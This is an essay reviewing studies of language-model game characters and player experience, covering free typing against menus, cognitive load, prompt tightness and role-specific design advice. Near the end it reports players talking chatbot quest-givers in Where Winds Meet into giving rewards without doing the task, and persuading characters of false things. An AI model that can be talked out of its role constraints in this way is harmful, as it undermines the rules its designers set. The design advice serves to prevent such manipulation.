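Many of the newer evaluations don't involve players either. In *CitySim* (2025), GPT-4o judged simulated residents with needs, feelings and long-term goals to be more human-like than those in simpler systems. *MemRole* (2026) also uses a model as judge, and is useful mainly for its list of memory errors. A character may miss the memory that explains its decision, bring up an irrelevant one, or consult its memory when the current conversation is enough. Ilse would be making the second error if she mentioned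 the lost boat every time someone said hello.

*LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner* (2025) describes a character whose language model chooses a goal while a conventional planner works out the steps. In a test with a person trapped in a car, the character always tried to help. When it was an ordinary passer-by and no firefighters were around, it called them. But it didn't always follow the personality in its prompt, which the researchers attribute to common sense the model learned in training. This tendency to help suits a heroic character, but a designer who wants a cowardly one to run away should test whether it does.

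*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) reports one of the few recent tests with people, in which 15 players fought three kinds of computer-controlled team. Nine players chose the team with a language model as planner as the most human-like, five chose a team that had learned by trial and error, and one chose a team that followed hand-written rules. Players liked opponents that seemed to adapt to them. However, a split at least as uneven as nine to five would happen by chance about 42% of the time, and no team's average human-likeness rating was above neutral. Asking which team was most human-like is also closer to testing player believability than the illusion of life.

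A goal is also less convincing if the character can't act on it. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a study in which 28 people played *Minecraft* for half an hour with two GPT-4 characters. Talking freely gave the players new ways to cooperate, but the characters' limited ability to perceive and act in the game held back their progress. If Ilse promises to wait on the far bank but the game can't move her boat there, players may think she broke her promise.

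The same survey points out that short dialogue tests can't answer the questions that lasting characters raise. Song (2025), in *LLM-Driven NPCs*, built a prototype that lets players talk to the same character in a game and on Discord, with one shared record of the conversations. The prototype shows that such a character is feasible, but nobody measured whether the shared record made the character more believable.

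### Acting when nobody has spoken

Ilse could have a goal, a good memory and a changing story and still do nothing until a player typed something. The test with the cartoon bulls was too poor to show whether acting unprompted helps, but *Bounded Autonomy* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical way to do it in a live multiplayer game. Each player has a character that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Every 40 seconds, the program gives the character a chance to act. Players' instructions come first, then responses to other characters. If there are neither, the character does something on its own.

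Characters that can start conversations may also never finish them. The game therefore makes each further reply less likely. If s is the number of steps since a character started the exchange, counting its opening action as 1, the chance of another reply is

P = max(0, 1 − 0.2(s − 1))

The first reply is certain, the second has an 80% chance, and an exchange can have at most five replies. Under this rule, only about 4% of exchanges would reach the fifth.

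The program also matches each action the model proposes to one of 378 that the game can perform, and uses a safe default if none is close enough. The researchers interviewed two long-term players, who thought of the characters as lasting social beings and disliked lines that seemed out of character. Two people are too few to establish anything, and the study didn't compare these characters with ones that only responded.

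A fixed timer might be a poor choice for Ilse, because a ferrywoman who speaks every 40 seconds would soon seem like the shopkeeper who keeps shouting "Fresh fish!" The game could instead call the model when something happens that affects her goals. For example, if the wind drops while the player is still on the bank, she might call out, "Four coins, and we go now."

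## Free conversation compared with scripted lines

When Ilse calls out, "Four coins, and we go now," a scripted game would offer the player a menu, perhaps to pay, haggle or walk away. With free conversation, the player can call the price robbery, ask after her brother or recite a poem. A studio considering free conversation needs to know whether players enjoy it more, which a believable Ilse doesn't guarantee.

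### Three changes at once

A studio that replaces a scripted character with one driven by a language model usually changes three things. A model generates the replies, players type or speak instead of choosing from a menu, and they have to wait for each answer. If players then enjoy the game less, the cause could be poor replies, the effort of thinking of something to say, or the wait.

Generated replies and free input don't have to go together:

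| | Writers wrote the replies | A model generates the replies |
|---|---|---|
| **Players choose from a menu** | An ordinary dialogue tree | A character that rewords its scripted lines |
| **Players type or speak freely** | *Façade* | Ilse |

A comparison between a dialogue tree and Ilse tests the whole package at once.

### A campus game in two versions

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a game. The 130 participants, aged about 21 on average, played a new student organising a campus culture week. Half of them met scripted characters and chose from menus. The others typed whatever they liked to characters that ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. The tasks, story and graphics were the same in both versions.

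Players rated their mental effort, or cognitive load, after each of seven tasks, and rated the game as a whole at the end. Across the tasks, cognitive load was 0.79 points higher with free conversation on a seven-point scale. These are the main ratings from the end of the game:

| Measure | Scripted, with menus | Language model, with free typing | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall experience | 5.82 | 5.65 | 0.195 |
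| Satisfaction | 5.74 | 5.45 | 0.102 |
| Autonomy | 5.07 | 5.74 | below 0.001 |
| Social presence | 5.40 | 5.48 | 0.639 |
| Effort of expressing oneself | 3.60 | 4.75 | below 0.001 |
| Uncertainty about replies | 3.46 | 4.17 | 0.003 |
| Usability | 6.10 | 5.41 | below 0.001 |
| Trust | 5.85 | 5.47 | 0.020 |

Players of the free-conversation version felt freer to pursue their own ideas, but they found it harder to use and trusted it less. "Trust" here means confidence that the characters understand what players write and answer usefully, so a character who lies convincingly could still score well.

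Overall experience scores did not differ significantly between the two versions. The published figures imply that the true difference probably lies between 0.42 points in favour of the scripted version and 0.09 points in favour of the free one, so a large benefit from free conversation is unlikely, at least in this game. However, three of the six statements behind the score are about whether players coped with the tasks, and none is about whether they had fun.

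Social presence, the measure closest to believability, includes the feeling of interacting with a "real, responsive character". The scripted characters scored almost as high on this measure as the generated ones. Both groups most often chose the negotiation over the event's budget as the moment when a character seemed most present (19 of the 65 players with menus and 17 of the 65 who typed). A well-written argument can apparently feel like an argument with a person even when the player only picks lines from a list.

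#### Where the extra effort came from

Hsu and colleagues used mediation analysis to look for the reasons behind these differences. It estimates how much of a difference between two groups runs through some third thing, such as the effort of finding words:

indirect effect = a × b

The free version raised the effort of finding words by about 1.15 points (a). The published indirect effect, a × b, is 0.24, so among players of the same version, cognitive load must rise by roughly 0.21 points with each extra point of that effort (b). The effort of finding words would then explain about 0.24 of the 0.79-point difference in cognitive load. Uncertainty about how the characters would reply explained another 0.08.

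The free version's greater autonomy raised overall experience by 0.16 points, while lower trust reduced it by 0.19 and lower usability reduced it by 0.40. A player who finds a game hard to use will probably also trust it less, so these estimates overlap and can't simply be added together.

Mediation analysis can't prove causation. Some of the survey questions are also nearly the same, so it isn't surprising that people who reported putting a lot of effort into expressing themselves also reported a lot of mental effort.

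The distinction between effort and uncertainty is still useful for designers, because a better model should reduce uncertainty by making replies more reliable, but players will still have to think of something to say.

#### Seven tasks, no winner

Free conversation took more effort in every task, but no task gave players a significantly better or worse experience:

| Task | Cognitive load, scripted | Cognitive load, free | Experience, scripted | Experience, free |
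|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 3.25 | 3.83 | 5.59 | 5.64 |
| Making a friend | 3.25 | 4.16 | 5.76 | 5.66 |
| Running errands | 4.46 | 5.06 | 5.53 | 5.58 |
| Placing boxes together | 3.84 | 4.33 | 5.54 | 5.35 |
| Finding a lost key | 5.20 | 5.57 | 5.20 | 5.18 |
| Negotiating the budget | 5.25 | 5.69 | 5.21 | 5.17 |
| Creating a promotional image | 3.04 | 5.14 | 5.13 | 5.13 |

The image task accounts for more than a third of the total difference in cognitive load. Players who typed had to come up with the design themselves, which is more work than picking from a menu of ready-made ideas. They may also have been tired of typing by then, because this task always came last. But coming up with the design may be the point of the task. Of the 21 players with menus who thought this task suited menus least, ten complained of limited creative freedom and eight of a lack of challenge.

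Players had clearer opinions about which tasks suited which kind of conversation. Of the 65 who typed their own lines, 17 said free conversation was best for casual chat and 16 said making a friend, the two most common answers. Eighteen thought it suited placing boxes least, mostly because a few fixed instructions would have been enough. Players who used menus thought them best for finding the key and negotiating the budget, because the options made the reasoning clearer or saved them some thinking.

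No type of player clearly found free conversation easier or more enjoyable than others did. Among the 65 players who used it, age, typing skill, social anxiety and experience with AI did not reliably predict cognitive load or enjoyment. Extraverted and neurotic players seemed to find it more effortful, but those results were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the researchers had measured personality with a single tick-box question. The sample was also too small to detect most weak relationships.

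### Changing one thing at a time

Rimer, Ploug and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to NPCs*, describe a role-playing game built to separate some of these changes. One version uses an ordinary dialogue tree, and three use a language model: one rewords the scripted lines, one mixes scripted and free dialogue, and one lets players say anything. *Quest of Aivengarde* (2026) evaluates the game with 64 players and suggests that the fully open version led to longer and more natural conversations. Casual players found that version particularly engaging. Hsu and colleagues found no sign of this in their own data.

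The longer conversations are weak evidence in favour of free talk, because a dialogue tree eventually runs out of lines. The main benefits appeared in the fully open version rather than the reworded one, which may mean that players care more about being able to talk freely than about fresh wording. However, a sample of 64 people is small for comparing four versions.

In *Exploring Presence in Interactions with LLM-Driven NPCs*, Christiansen, Hollensberg and colleagues (2024) used the same language model in two versions of a virtual reality murder mystery and changed only how players talked to the characters. Some players spoke aloud, and others used traditional dialogue boxes. Those who spoke felt more immersed, but social presence was similar in both versions. According to *Dialogs with GenAI NPCs* (Zargham, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), open speech also overloaded and confused some players.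 This fits the campus results fairly well. In both games, free input changed how players felt about their own part in the conversation but did little to make the characters seem more present.

Games can also combine free speech with scripted replies. *A Voice-Controlled Dialogue System for NPC Interaction using Large Language Models* (Wevelsiep, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which players see the usual dialogue options but can say them in their own words. A language model works out which option they mean, and the game plays the reply a writer prepared for it. Only 14 people compared this with pointing and clicking, so the study provides limited evidence. The design is still attractive because players have some freedom in what they say, while the character can't invent places that aren't in the game.

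A master's thesis, *Investigating Player Preferences for NPC Interaction in Video Games*, compared free speech, free typing and fixed options. Players preferred both free methods to the fixed options, which they found restrictive but good for keeping the story coherent. They valued speech for its realism and typing for its precision. The thesis tested only one type of character, and during the study an outside company changed the service behind the character, so some players may have had better conversations than others.

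#### Nobody has isolated the wait

None of these studies changed only the waiting time, so we can't tell how much of the drop in usability comes from the wait. Players' complaints are a poor guide to its effect. Players of the virtual reality interrogation waited almost seven seconds for each answer and complained only mildly. In the game by Zargham and colleagues, two players out of 48 mentioned a slight delay, while 37 reported trouble with speech recognition, which may have made them care less about an extra second of waiting.

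Instant answers aren't necessarily best, either. Hsu and colleagues cite a study of ordinary chatbots by Gnewuch and colleagues (2022) with "opposing effects of response time" in its title. People expect some pause before a reply, and a ferrywoman who answers a difficult question instantly might seem not to have thought about it.

A scripted character is the best way to test how a delay before answering affects players' ratings, because the words can stay the same. A designer could have Ilse answer immediately, after two seconds or after six, and compare the ratings. In a second test, she could fill the six seconds by, for example, looking at the sky or muttering "Hm". Fillers may help, but if Ilse mutters "Hm" before all fifty of her answers, players will probably get tired of it.

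Developers can also shorten the wait that players notice. In the detective game described in *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (Figueiredo and Elumeze, 2025), characters began speaking as soon as the model had finished the first sentence. Early testers couldn't tell whether the characters were listening, so the developers added a live transcript and a signal that showed when the microphone was on. A silence is probably worse when the player doesn't know the reason for it.

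### Tight and loose prompts

A studio that chooses free conversation still has to decide how closely the character prompt should control it. Figueiredo and Elumeze tested this in *The Interview*, a game in which the player applies for a job as a detective. A senior detective, the Interviewer, sets the task and judges the player's reasoning. The player questions two suspects: Sarah, who committed the murder, and her lover Mark, who has falsely confessed. All three characters used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and players spoke to them aloud.

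The tight prompt contained detailed personalities, rules and facts about the case. Mark, for example, starts out anxious and uncooperative. He becomes defensive if the player says "you're lying" and remorseful if the player says "you were manipulated". The loose prompt described each role only briefly and left the rest to the model.

Ten people played both versions, one with a tight prompt and one with a loose prompt, for about 30 minutes each. Half started with the tight prompt. They rated 28 statements on believability, engagement, consistency and technical problems, and none of the differences between the versions was significant after correction. The average rating was 4.28 out of 5 with the tight prompt and 4.07 with the loose one.

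The study was too small to show that prompts make no difference. The largest gap in average scores was for "I noticed repetitive or unnatural content", at 3.43 with the tight prompt and 2.57 with the loose one. With at most ten players, those averages are possible only if seven of them answered. In their comments, players called the tight version "steady" but sometimes "on-rails", and the loose one livelier but sometimes confusing. These comments suggest a trade-off, but testing it would require a much larger study.

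#### A steadier interviewer and duller suspects

Figueiredo and Elumeze then redesigned the tight prompt. For each line the player spoke, the new program looked up the relevant facts and earlier dialogue, picked out the character's rules for that situation, and gave the model only those. Another copy of GPT-4o compared the new program's replies with those from the original tight prompt on 60 scripted questions, 20 for each character. It rated the replies from 1 to 4 for variety, relevance and freedom from contradictions.

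The researchers concluded that the extra structure made the Interviewer more stable but the suspects less believable. The suspects' relevance fell from 3.50 to 2.85 and their variety from 3.20 to 2.75. The paper doesn't give separate scores for the Interviewer, but if the suspects' figures cover both Mark and Sarah, the overall averages imply that the Interviewer's relevance rose from about 2.8 to 3.1.

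The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The judge never rated believability, so "less believable" is the researchers' interpretation of lower relevance and variety. The paper is also inconsistent, reporting in one place that both suspects got worse and in another that only Mark did while Sarah hardly changed. No player tried the redesigned version, and the judge never compared it with the loose prompt.

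It still makes sense that different roles need different amounts of structure, because an interviewer who changes the rules halfway through spoils the game, while a suspect who always gives the same smooth answer is no fun to question. But this argument rests mostly on how detective stories work, and the experiment adds little to it.

### What players say about talking freely

Players' own accounts may explain a disappointing score when ratings alone do not. Cox and Ooi (2023) analysed player feedback on a commercial game with language-model characters and used it to write guidelines for designers. Such feedback comes from people who chose to play the game, so it may be more natural than a laboratory interview, but it leaves out people who didn't buy the game because the "AI" label put them off.

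For *LLM-Powered NPCs*, Trukhin, Isaksson and Eladhari (2026) interviewed and observed people who used Mantella, an unofficial add-on for the fantasy game *Skyrim*. Mantella lets players talk aloud to the game's existing characters, who can remember earlier conversations (PC Gamer, *This Skyrim mod makes NPCs AI chatterboxes*). The researchers report that conversations felt more natural than scripted ones, that characters developed distinct personalities, and that players felt more control and more reason to play again. Players also encountered slow replies and incoherent answers, and the researchers concluded that the characters needed clear limits to keep the story consistent. This case study covers a few conversations with characters the players may have known for years, so some of the pleasure may have come from hearing those characters say something new.

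#### Lost laptops and pirates

Zargham and colleagues describe more precisely what goes wrong. Their 48 players explored a virtual office and talked to four characters to find a lost laptop. None of them played a scripted version. The developers built the game in 2023 with a commercial service, so today's models would probably avoid some of the mistakes.

Twenty-eight players said that speaking to the characters was their favourite part, and 16 praised the freedom to say what they wanted. But 14 were frustrated by unhelpful replies such as "Sorry, I don't know about that!", 13 received false information, and 15 found the conversations somewhat artificial. One player noticed that the characters always ended by offering more help, which "made it seem programmed". This is another example of the language model behaving like a helpful assistant instead of the character.

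Players cared a great deal about whether characters were useful. Twelve chose their favourite character because it helped them, and 16 disliked a character because it didn't. A maintenance man who can't remember the code for the server room mainly gets in the player's way, even if he is charming.

False answers kept one player wondering, "Did he lie? Did he not lie?", which the player found tiring. Another player thought that being lied to made a character feel "more human". The characters' false answers were often errors by the model. Players can enjoy a lie if they believe a person with a reason to lie is behind it, but they probably won't keep enjoying it once they discover there was no reason.

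Speech recognition produced the strangest failure. The program heard "clips" and "mailing" as "ships" and "sailing", and the character began treating the player as a sea captain and wishing them luck with the treasure. The model's replies made sense given the misheard words, but to the player the character no longer seemed like an office worker. Half of the players blamed themselves or their accents for recognition problems, so a low number of complaints doesn't mean the software works.

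#### Ketchup in old China

*Where Winds Meet*, a martial-arts game set in historical China, has tested free conversation on a much larger scale. Players can type to many of its minor characters and make friends with them. According to The World of Chinese (2026), the game's international version, released in November 2025, reached 15 million players, and 88% of its player reviews on the Steam store were positive.

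The score is weak evidence about the conversations, because most of the game is fighting and exploring. GamingBolt's *What's the Deal With Where Winds Meet's NPC Chatbots?* points out that the chat characters don't replace the main ones or affect the central story. The safest conclusion is that the chatbots didn't stop the game from being popular.

Many players immediately tried to break the characters. PC Gamer reported that one player had persuaded a character that he was the father of her unborn child, and GamingBolt described a character who went from believing in a pregnancy to believing that the player was dead. Another character told a player that tomatoes "weren't known in China back then", although the conversation was set in that period. The fact was right, but the character stated it from a modern point of view.

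Some players loved the chatbot characters in *Where Winds Meet*. De Meo praised the "hilarious interactions" in *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game's Best Feature*, and PC Gamer also found players who enjoyed talking to the characters in earnest. A character who believes anything can be very entertaining, but players would struggle to say what he wants.

Others objected to the chatbots before speaking to one. PC Gamer quoted someone who had planned to download the game until they heard about the chatbots. PCGamesN's *Wuxia action RPG Where Winds Meet rockets up the Steam charts* linked such reactions to the fear that AI threatens studios and their workers. Better dialogue won't win these people over, and they don't volunteer for studies of language-model characters. To learn how many there are, a studio has to ask people who haven't agreed to play.

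GosuGamers' *Where Winds Meet players outsmart AI NPCs to easily get sidequest rewards* describes how players soon found that they could talk some quest-givers into handing over a reward without doing the job.

### What to fix for each role

Nobody has compared tight and loose designs for a quest-giver, a suspect and a companion in one properly sized study, so the following advice combines the evidence above with some guesswork:

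| Role | What to fix | What to leave open | Complaint that shows the choice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quest-giver | The task, the reward and what counts as finished | Small talk, mood and wording | "I talked her into paying me for nothing" |
| Suspect | What happened, what the suspect knows and which lies they tell | How they dodge a question and when they lose their temper | "I couldn't tell whether he was lying or the game was broken" |
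| Companion | Which actions are possible, and that a promise leads to one | Banter, opinions and how to interpret an order | "She said yes and then just stood there" |

#### Quest-givers

The model should never determine whether a player has earned a reward. If Ilse offers ten coins for the return of her stolen oars, the game's code should check whether the player has brought them. A player who types "I already gave you the oars, remember?" can then confuse Ilse but won't get the coins. The model can control only how she reacts, and she might reasonably be insulted.

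Menus are also useful here, and Hsu and colleagues suggest combining ready-made options with free typing. In a ferry scene, for example, a button marked "Pay four coins" can handle the crossing, while a text box lets curious players ask about the lender. The designer shouldn't script the small talk as well, because players noticed when Catherine, the hacker on Discord, kept repeating her prepared replies. A comment like "She says the same thing every time" is a sign that the design relies too much on scripted lines.

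#### Suspects

The model's mistakes are especially harmful when it plays a suspect, because a suspect has to lie. Suppose a smuggler says he spent Tuesday night at the mill. If the designer planned this lie, the miller can contradict it and the player can catch the smuggler. If the model invented it, the game may have no miller, and the player could waste half an hour looking for one.

The designer can list the smuggler's lies in his prompt, along with the evidence that would make him give up each one, and have the game save anything new he claims. He might laugh off an accusation, change the subject or become angry, as long as his story has him at the mill every time. After the game, the designer can reveal the solution and ask players whether his lies now make sense. If players complain that he felt "on-rails", the prompt probably fixes his wording as well as his story.

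#### Companions

Studios seem keen on companion characters. At the AI and Games Conference in November 2026, Hyunseung Kim of Krafton presented PUBG Ally, a teammate in a shooting game that players can talk to, in *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026). Another talk, *Brains on the Battlefield* (2026), described teammates for *Starship Troopers: Extermination* that follow spoken orders. A language model turns each order into dialogue and a plan for the squad, while the game's existing systems handle movement. This division makes sense because the model can choose only actions that the game can carry out. The published descriptions of the two talks include no player ratings.

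A companion that speaks well can still be bad at helping the player. A *PC Gamer* writer reported nearly dying in *Skyrim* because a ChatGPT-powered companion repeatedly failed the game's easiest puzzle. Players of the campus game also thought that free typing suited joint tasks least. Designers therefore have reason to take seriously the complaint that a button would have been quicker, and adding one may solve the problem.

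Timing matters more for a companion than for other characters, because some of the player's orders can't wait for a language model to respond. If the player is in Ilse's boat and shouts "Left!" as a rock appears, the game should turn the boat at once. Her spoken reply, such as a complaint about being told how to steer, can come three seconds later.
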